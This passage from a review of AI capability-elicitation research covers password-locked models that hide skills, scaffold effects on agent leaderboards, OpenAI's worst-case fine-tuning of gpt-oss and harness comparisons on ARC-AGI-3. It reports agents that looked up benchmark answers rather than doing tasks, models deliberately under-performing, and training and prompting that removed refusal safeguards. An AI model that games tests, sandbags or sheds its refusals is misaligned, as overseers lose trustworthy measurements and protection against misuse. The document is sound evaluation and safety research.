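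The planted ability is probably also easier to recover than one an ordinary model fails to show. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models to produce strong answers whenever the password appeared, so the models had recently had a lot of practice at giving them. An ordinary model may have picked up a skill from scattered documents and never used it in a complete solution. The team therefore considers its results more informative about deliberate hiding than about ordinary elicitation failures. The fact that one demonstration can restore a locked model is no reason to expect one to bring out everything an ordinary model can do.

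Results can also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour, as *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found for methods that examine a model's internal workings. Basani, Tan and Li warn that fine-tuning a deceptive test model may erase the deception it is supposed to expose and so create an illusion of success. Erasing the deception is enough for someone who only wants to recover the hidden ability. But if almost any training erases it, success is little evidence of which method would work on a model that under-performs for other reasons. A model might even resist the testers' training. Finke and colleagues, whose own test model resisted longer than earlier ones, regard success on easily unlocked models as weak evidence.

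Failures in these tests may generalize to ordinary models better than successes do. If RL can't recover an ability that researchers deliberately trained into a model, a failed RL run on an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The same applies to fine-tuning on poor demonstrations.

### When a test gives an upper bound

A test score shows what one team got a model to do, so on its own it is a lower bound on what the model can do. A risk assessment needs an upper bound. Redwood Research argues that a test can provide one if the testers have at least as much skill, labour and access to published methods as the likely misusers. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone.

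The locked models help show what such a team should be able to do. A team that only writes prompts is a poor substitute for likely users who can fine-tune the model on good demonstrations. The bound also has to apply to a stated period, because no team can match everything that researchers will discover about fine-tuning and scaffolding in the coming years. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the case for a test like OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of its gpt-oss models is stronger when a developer plans to publish them.

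Redwood separately considers what a model might do in use when no user is trying to bring out the ability. Fine-tuning can bound this only if three conditions hold. The model has to under-perform on the training tasks as well as on the test, but Taylor and colleagues trained on tasks that their models already attempted honestly. The training also has to penalise under-performance, and demonstrations from a weaker model may reward it. Lastly, training has to lead the model to the better behaviour, which RL largely failed to do on mathematics when the starting answers were very poor.

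These conditions become harder to meet as models overtake the people who test them, because people can't demonstrate or reliably judge work they can't do. The best approach for a model may also differ from the human one. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts, so training them to work like the experts could lower their scores. Researchers can't use locked models to test how well elicitation would work in such cases, because they can measure recovery only up to a level of performance they have already seen.

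## Scaffold effects in leaderboards and published papers

Controlled scaffold experiments are expensive, so most of them cover a few models on one kind of task. Public leaderboards contain many more scores, and some list the same model in two or more scaffolds. Researchers can reuse these scores to see how much scaffolds matter across many models and benchmarks. But nobody chose the combinations of model and scaffold for this purpose, so a scaffold that was run mainly with strong models will look better than it is.

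### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, aimed to make agent scores comparable. They chose nine benchmarks covering programming, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. Only two of these had earlier results for four or more of the models they were interested in, all tested with the same scaffold. They built software that runs agents on all nine benchmarks and records each agent's accuracy, cost and full log. Their 21,730 runs with nine models cost about $40,000. The leaderboard, known as HAL, has since grown.

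Most of HAL's benchmarks have a specialist scaffold, designed for that benchmark. HAL also runs many models in a generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. To search the web, for example, it writes and runs a short search program. Later studies estimate scaffold effects from the difference between a model's scores in the two scaffolds.

The logs showed that some scores did not measure ability. Kapoor and colleagues excluded a customer-service scaffold after discovering that a data leak had invalidated its results. Without that check, readers could have mistaken the leak's effect for a benefit of the scaffold. In other runs, agents looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of doing the task.

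### Whether scaffolds explain more than models

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, re-analysed HAL's scores for 18 models. They started with a regression that predicts the log-odds of an agent's accuracy s from its cost and the benchmark:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = benchmark effect + b · ln(cost)

Gundlach and colleagues' regression of scores on cost and benchmark had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so those two variables accounted for about half of the variation in scores, after adjusting for the number of variables. They then fitted the regression again with a label for each model, and separately with a label for each scaffold. The scaffold labels raised the adjusted R² by more than the model labels did. Adding both kinds of label one after the other gave similar results in either order. They concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models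 do.

The regression does not show that changing the scaffold alters accuracy more than changing the model, because it holds cost constant. When HAL launched, its models cost between $0.10 and $15 per million input tokens, and the more capable ones tended to be more expensive. The cost of a run therefore indicates a good deal about which model produced it, which leaves less for the model labels to explain.

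Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which gives them an advantage over models in the regression. Gundlach and colleagues built up the regression in steps to avoid crediting scaffolds with differences between benchmarks, but this doesn't remove the advantage. Suppose model A beats model B by 20 points on a programming benchmark and loses by 20 points on a web benchmark. Each model has a single label for both benchmarks, so the differences cancel and the model labels explain neither. Now suppose a specialist programming scaffold beats a generalist scaffold by 20 points on the first benchmark, and a specialist web scaffold loses to the generalist by 20 points on the second. Each specialist has its own label, so the scaffold labels explain both differences. A fairer test would let each model's effect vary between benchmarks too.

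Gundlach and colleagues call their analysis, which Claude Opus carried out under their guidance, a first pass. Nearly all their comparisons use HAL's generalist scaffold as the baseline, and they note that the other scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. They also warn that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed HAL's data without holding cost constant. When they pooled all nine benchmarks, they found roughly an even chance that models differ more than scaffolds do. HAL's scores therefore don't establish whether the model or the scaffold matters more.

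The re-analysis gives clearer evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. On GAIA, the benchmark Starace used, switching from the generalist to a specialist research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the specialist scaffold consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. The two patterns were about equally common across HAL.

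### Up to 100 times cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues also plotted, for each scaffold, the best accuracy reached at each level of cost. In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as the generalist for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, which would make the specialist scaffold in those cases worth about two years of progress.

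A cost ratio at equal accuracy, like a compute-equivalent gain, can be large even when the difference in accuracy is modest. If each tenfold increase in spending on the generalist scaffold adds only 5 points, a specialist scaffold with a 10-point lead will look 100 times cheaper.

The two systems in such a comparison may also use different models, because each scaffold's curve joins the best results of several models. Suppose the generalist scaffold reaches 40% only with an expensive model, at $300 per run, and a specialist scaffold reaches 40% with a cheap one, at $3. The user saves 99%, but much of the saving comes from using a cheaper model, which the specialist scaffold makes good enough to reach 40%. Ndzomga (2026) found in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that the cost per task on HAL's version of SWE-bench ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1, a factor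 of 400.

According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, HAL's page for one of its benchmarks, the reported costs also leave out the savings from caching, which lets a provider charge less for text it has already processed. They therefore probably overstate the actual cost of scaffolds that send the model a long history at every step. Specialist scaffolds do not always save money, since some improve accuracy only by using many more tokens.

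### Whether models keep their rank

Someone choosing a model may care more about how it ranks against the alternatives than about its exact score. A scaffold that helped every model equally would not change the ranking. Gundlach and colleagues compared model rankings under two scaffolds using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The chance that a random pair of models keeps its order is (τ + 1)/2. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so a pair kept its order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the rankings were largely the same.

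Some reordering would happen without any change of scaffold, because HAL tested most combinations of model and scaffold only once. In the customer-service test by Zhang and colleagues, one combination scored 73.3% the first time and 86.7% when repeated. This difference is half as large as the biggest one they found between scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues used a statistical model that separates random variation from real differences. They analysed 29,923 HAL runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. For each benchmark, they estimated how far two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models:

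agreement = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + 3.29/n)

M is the variance of the differences between models that hold across tasks and scaffolds. T measures how much the models' relative strengths change from task to task, and S measures how much they change from scaffold to scaffold. The number of tasks is n, and 3.29 is the variance the method assigns to the randomness of a single pass-or-fail result.

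Suppose M is 1, T is 0.5 and the benchmark has 50 tasks. If S is 0.1, the agreement is 0.86. If S is 1, it falls to 0.49, and adding tasks can raise it only to M/(M + S), or 0.50. More tasks reduce the noise in each scaffold's ranking, but they don't change which models do better with which scaffold.

The estimates for HAL ranged from very low to high:

| | Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) |
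|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 | 34 |
| Scaffolds | 2 | 3 |
| Combinations tested | 23 | 56 |
| Agreement between scaffolds | 0.151 | 0.852 |
| 95% interval | 0.004 to 0.577 | 0.631 to 0.947 |

The intervals are wide because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, the two scaffolds' rankings could be almost unrelated or agree moderately well. The two intervals still do not overlap, so agreement probably differs between these benchmarks. The estimates also depend on which models HAL included, since closely matched models are harder to rank consistently.

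Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models when their results are averaged over the available scaffolds. Adding unlimited tasks to Online Mind2Web would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability much more, from about 0.44 for a single benchmark to 0.75.

Ndzomga found that rankings stay stable while absolute scores shift, which may seem to contradict this. Ndzomga wanted to know whether a benchmark could drop some of its tasks to save money. The data covered seven HAL benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with results for 101 agents in 23 scaffolds. One test held out all the agents that used a particular scaffold, chose a subset of tasks using the other agents' results, and predicted how the held-out agents would do on the full benchmark. With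 the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings agreed on about 90% of pairs of agents. The predictions of absolute scores were less accurate, with an average R² of 0.65, compared with 0.90 when only one agent at a time was held out.

Ndzomga ranks complete systems, each a model paired with a scaffold, while Hardy and colleagues measure how well scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. Suppose model A scores 60% in scaffold X and 30% in scaffold Y, while model B scores 50% and 40%. Half of the tasks may be enough to put these four systems in the right order, which is what Ndzomga tested. But A beats B in X and loses to it in Y, which lowers the agreement between scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, that agreement was only 0.151, although Ndzomga's rank correlation stayed above 0.90 with an unfamiliar scaffold. Hardy and colleagues also found that HAL ranks complete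 systems very reliably, with values from 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which combination of model and scaffold to use even when it doesn't reliably show which model is better.

### Matched scores on software tasks

Some published scores allow a direct comparison of one model in two scaffolds. SWE-bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench Verified but has harder, longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified Mini is HAL's 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified.

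| Model | Benchmark | Lower score, % | Higher score, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9 (SEAL) | 55.4 (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 50.5 (Terminus-2) | 54.7 (Codex) | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-bench Pro | 38.3 (Terminus-2) | 50.7 (Codex) | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-bench Pro | 37.4 (Terminus-2) | 52.1 (Codex) | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34 (HAL generalist) | 68 (SWE-agent) | 34 |
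| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12 (HAL generalist) | 46 (SWE-agent) | 34 |

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the two scores for Opus 4.5 from a leaderboard kept by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The scores differ by 9.5 points. That is about twice the spread among the six leading models in SEAL, a standard scaffold for comparing models on this benchmark, where they scored between 41.0% and 45.9%.

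Other scores for Opus 4.5 suggest that SEAL may be a weak baseline. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 51.4% with Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line, and Anthropic reported 51.6%. However, the Center for AI Safety had also applied several fixes to its evaluation, so the scaffold may not explain all of the difference between its score and SEAL's 45.9%.

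The GPT-5.4 comparison has fewer confounding differences because one team tested both scaffolds. The smaller models gained most from Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. In Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 led the nano version by 13 points, but in Codex it led by less than 3. METR had found no benefit from Codex for GPT-5, an earlier model. The results may differ because OpenAI trained its newer models more heavily for Codex, or because METR's own scaffold was a stronger baseline than Terminus-2's bare command line.

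The 34-point differences on SWE-bench Verified Mini are too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 tasks. But GPT-5's score of 12% suggests that the generalist scaffold was poorly suited to these tasks. Zhang and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5's score on the full SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 11 points between scaffolds.

Pimpale and colleagues used a similar contrast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). On SWE-bench Verified, their low-elicitation scores came from testing 17 models in one simple scaffold, and their high-elicitation scores were other teams' best results on the public leaderboard. They forecast that by January 2026 the leading models would reach 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. On Cybench, a set of security tasks, the two forecasts were closer, at 55% and 66%. The high-elicitation scores may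 also reflect larger budgets and the selection of the best of many agents, so these differences can't be attributed to scaffolds alone.

### Scaffold gains and scoring corrections

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce specific results from a scientific paper, given the paper's code and data. In December 2025, the HAL team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with HAL's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code. Correcting the scoring raised the Claude Code result to 95%.

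The team had originally run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, so the checking program rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth because its data were no longer online. Few agents had exposed these faults when the benchmark was new, because the best score then was around 20%.

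The corrections might also have raised CORE-Agent's score of 42%, or 19 of 45 tasks. If none of its failures was a scoring error, its corrected score would be 19 of 44, or 43%. If all eight regraded tasks had been wrongly marked as failures, it would be 27 of 44, or 61%. The scaffold gain under correct scoring is therefore between 34 and 52 points, and the published gain of 36 points is near the bottom of that range.

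Before the corrections, the other Claude models gained less or even lost:

| Score, % | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51 | about 42 |

Four of the six model pairs change order between the scaffolds, although Sonnet 4.5 led Opus 4.5 by only one task in CORE-Agent. Gundlach and colleagues also found a negative rank correlation between these two scaffolds. This is compatible with the high agreement of 0.852 on the same benchmark, because that estimate covers 34 models that range much more widely in ability, and most of them were never run in Claude Code.

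The HAL team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The team has tested neither explanation. It designed HAL assuming that one scaffold could serve all models fairly, but now doubts this.

### Making disclosure a condition of comparison

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed that benchmark scores for agents on long tasks should not count as valid comparisons between models unless the scaffold is disclosed. Evaluators would either run every model in one specified scaffold or test at least two models in at least two scaffolds and report how much the model and the scaffold each affect the score. Each score would come with a "harness card" describing the scaffold's tools, limits, memory, retries, checks and permissions.

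The demonstration of the method used three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one added retries and better management of the model's context, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Score, % | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
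| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Every model improved with each step. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, and in six of nine comparisons, changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models. Three of these reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one run out of 200.

The ratio of 7.8 also depends heavily on the study's design. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on another leaderboard and scaffolds that differed as much as possible in how they handle errors. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every scaffold, the ratio would have been about 0.18. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that 7.8 is typical, and they limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability.

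One objection to the proposal is that scaffolds will stop mattering because more capable models will manage their own memory and errors. Zhang and colleagues reply that scaffolds have become more elaborate as models have improved. The Opus 4.5 result partly supports them, since that model gained more from a change of scaffold than its predecessors did. But the result shows only that a scaffold can hold a strong model back, and better models might still need less help.

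Others prefer a single standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues call this one valid approach but note that any standard will suit some models better than others. CORE-Agent was meant to be such a standard, and Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1 with it.

A more basic objection is that people use a model and scaffold together, so separating them is artificial. Guo and colleagues also treat performance as a property of the pair. Zhang and colleagues agree when someone is choosing a complete system, but argue that a ranking of models has to isolate the model's contribution. Gundlach and colleagues propose a compromise in which a leaderboard meant to predict ordinary use should use one fixed scaffold, the one people will actually use, and a leaderboard meant to find a model's maximum ability should report the best result from several scaffolds.

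Disclosing the scaffolds would not by itself make two scores comparable. A reader who learns that two models ran in different scaffolds knows that the comparison is doubtful, but not how large the error is. Testing every model in several scaffolds would measure the error, but it would cost much more. HAL's evaluations cost about $40,000 with at most two scaffolds on most benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that developers could disclose a scaffold they had picked because it favours their model.

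### The distance between tested models and the best available

Apart from scaffold effects, published papers can understate what AI systems can do because they often test old or cheap models. *Frontier Lag* measured this in 18,574 papers that evaluated language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. For each paper with enough data, it subtracted the Epoch Capabilities Index score of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

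The median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. However, only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the tests took place, so the audit had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Authors who report dates may also choose newer models, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between these figures.

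This gap compares two models, whereas a scaffold effect compares one model's results under different scaffolds. The index gives each model a fixed score regardless of the scaffold a paper used, so a study that tests the best available model without tools has a gap of zero, even if a good scaffold would have doubled its result. A study that uses an old model still has a large gap, even if its scaffold is excellent.

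*Frontier Lag* therefore records the reporting of scaffolds, tools and reasoning settings separately. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. In one illustration, the audit multiplies the effects of an older model, a missing scaffold and other shortcomings, which leaves about 12% of the best performance. The factor for the scaffold is 0.53, but the comparison behind it also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it does not measure the effect of the scaffold alone.

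## Developers' and benchmark operators' reports on single systems

Some of the most important figures on added capability come from reports on a single system, published by its developer or by the organisation that runs a benchmark. A developer may fine-tune a model for dangerous work before publishing its weights, to estimate the most capability an outsider could get from it. A team may also build a system around an existing model and report how much higher the system scores than the model alone.

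Developers reporting on a release's safety and builders reporting on a new system have different incentives. Too little effort on fine-tuning makes a release look safer than it is, while a weak baseline makes a new system look better than it is. Readers of a safety report should therefore check how much work went into the fine-tuned model, and readers of a report on a new system should check how well its builders tested the base model.

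### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for its worst case

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. OpenAI had trained them to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

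The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning (RL) software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The team used the same RL software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, the team also trained the model on specialist data and on web browsing. For cybersecurity, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a practice system to find hidden text.

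OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines a "High" level of capability. In biology, a model at this level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as one comparison because OpenAI had judged it to be below High in both fields. The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

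### What raised the biology scores

The four main biology tests cover long written answers about biological risks (Gryphon Free Response), multiple-choice questions on practical know-how (Tacit Knowledge), errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) and errors in unpublished ones (TroubleshootingBench). The fine-tuned model compared as follows:

| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
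|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 20% | higher | lower | within noise |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80% | lower | 1 point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | lower | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | lower | lower | significantly higher |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. Comparing it only with the fully fine-tuned version would have counted the removal of refusals as added knowledge, so Wallace and colleagues also tested a version that had received only the anti-refusal training. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. Much of the gain therefore came from elicitation in the narrow sense or from access to information on the web.

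The team had the model answer each Tacit Knowledge question several times and took the most common answer, but this did not raise accuracy. This would be expected if the model lacked the necessary facts, because it would then tend to repeat the same errors.

OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology-related data in gpt-oss's pretraining, so the team also looked at whether an attacker might gain by restoring it. o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction, did about as well in biology as gpt-oss after the same anti-refusal training. This suggests that restoring the data would not bring a quick gain, although the team did not try it.

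Wallace and colleagues worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

### Why cybersecurity training added so little

OpenAI kept professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test. Fine-tuning raised the score slightly, but not beyond the margin of error. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3. In a harder test, the model had to complete a whole operation in each of five simulated networks. Every model scored 0% without hints.

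These challenge scores are for pass@12, estimated from 16 runs. The team's confidence intervals are probably too low, because it computed pass@12 on bootstrap samples of those runs. If one run in 16 succeeded, the standard estimate of pass@12 is 0.75, but the bootstrap samples average only about 0.54. The intervals also run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers 90% rather than the stated 95%. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce skewed intervals. They used it for every model, so the comparison between models is less affected than the individual intervals.

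The additions that had helped in biology had little room to improve results in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks. It could browse the web, but did not try to in 74% of runs, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so further training had less to improve. METR had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about scaffolds for models that a developer had already fine-tuned well.

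The team tried other methods as well. It fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs by a precursor of o3, and it had the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best. Neither added more than 4 points. To estimate what persistence could achieve, the team fitted a curve to the results of repeated attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts give the same chance of success as only 10 independent ones. By this formula, the model would need about 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges, an extrapolation that Wallace and colleagues call naive. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but on a live system hundreds of failures would probably attract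 attention.

### Why the original model is not a sufficient baseline

The gain over the original model shows how much fine-tuning adds, but not whether the result is dangerous. Suppose a score of 60 marks the danger level. A model that rises from 20 to 45 has gained far more than one that rises from 58 to 62, but only the second is dangerous.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with o3 helps assess its absolute level of capability. If o3 is below High and the fine-tuned model is weaker than o3, the fine-tuned model should be below High too. Comparing it with other open models helps assess how much the release adds to what an attacker could already download. An ability that several public models share can still be dangerous, but withholding one more model does little to prevent its misuse. On most biology tests, at least one open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before malicious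 fine-tuning.

The team used special prompts to get past the other open models' refusals but did not fine-tune them. It therefore compared its best version of gpt-oss with versions of the other models that were probably weaker than they could have been. This mismatch makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, so the comparison supports the conclusion that the release added little.

The comparison with o3 depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. The comparison with open models could justify a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, that eventually reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute as well as added risk. They also note that their training data were limited and that more elaborate scaffolds might have raised the scores. The 2025 abstract ends by stating that the results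 contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The ICLR 2026 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* replaces this with a statement that the results led the team to believe the additional harm was limited.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

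METR made 17 of these recommendations, six of them urgent. It worked from a draft of the study, details of the training data and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not test the model itself or judge whether OpenAI should release it. The review also left out some routes to harm, such as a biology company retraining the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishing the new weights.

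Several of METR's urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. METR reported that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test except this one, out of four. The judgement that a model is below High could therefore depend heavily on ProtocolQA. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to train gpt-oss on more similar material. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran all the models and added training data on errors in protocols. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts. The extra training makes this result more convincing, because it targeted the weakness on which the conclusion depended.

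OpenAI declined a recommendation to run all the tests with best-of-N scaffolding, which makes several attempts and keeps the best. It had tried such scaffolding in some of them and expected little further gain. It also kept ProtocolQA in its criteria, despite a recommendation to drop it as an imperfect measure of real laboratory work.

METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and one, to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High, as partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it has internal thresholds, fixed in advance, but did not disclose them or the reasons for them. An outside reader therefore can't tell which measure of "expert level" a model would have to exceed. The study describes 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile expert's score, but the gpt-oss model card calls it the experts' consensus score and puts the median expert at 42%. On Tacit Knowledge,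 all the tested models beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the consensus score of 80%.

METR's independence was limited because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one.

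### Scores with and without tools in a model card

A model card or system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Malicious fine-tuning is an unusually demanding form of elicitation for such a document. The gpt-oss model card also reports a simpler comparison, with scores for the same model with and without tools at three levels of reasoning effort. These are the scores of gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, the competition mathematics test, and on HLE, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields:

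| Reasoning effort | AIME without tools | AIME with tools | HLE without tools | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4% | 72.9% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| Medium | 80.0% | 91.6% | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| High | 92.5% | 97.9% | 14.9% | 19.0% |

On AIME, tools add 22.5 points at low effort and only 5.4 at high effort, which suggests that a model that reasons longer needs tools less. But they remove 45% of failures at low effort and 72% at high effort, which suggests the opposite. On a set of graduate-level science questions, tools add no more than 1 point at any effort level. In competitive programming, they lower the smaller model's rating at low effort from 1366 to 1251.

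The scores with tools at high effort would not have shown any of this on their own. The model card is less informative about scaffolds. It describes its cybersecurity results as probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially, but it does not estimate by how much.

### One model in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark operator can make a cleaner comparison than most developers because it can run one model on the same private tasks in more than one scaffold. The ARC Prize Foundation did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people needed, so a model loses points for wasted moves as well as unsolved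 levels.

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, its private reasoning also persists from one request to the next, and a feature called compaction condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs below, with costs here rounded to the nearest $100:

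| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference in points | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
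| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The Provider Adapter harness added 35.9 points over the Standard harness at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. Changing the effort setting moved the Standard score by up to 45 points but the Provider Adapter score by only about 3. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting, so a larger budget can't explain the gain. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses.

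OpenAI had described the likely mechanism two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reports that the official harness then discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and short notes, but had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI did not publish a score for each setting alone, so its figures don't show how much each contributed.

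OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about whether memory belongs to the model under test. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning tests them under conditions few users will encounter. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal interface allows fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general system should manage with its own notes. The Standard score is therefore better for ranking models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter score is better for predicting what an OpenAI customer will get. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, though neither measures the model without a scaffold.

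Comparing models' scores from different harnesses produces large errors. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Of the 92-point difference, about 55 points separate the two models in that harness, and the remaining 37 come from changing Astra's harness and effort setting. As with fine-tuning and scaffolds, the split could be different if the harness were changed before the model.

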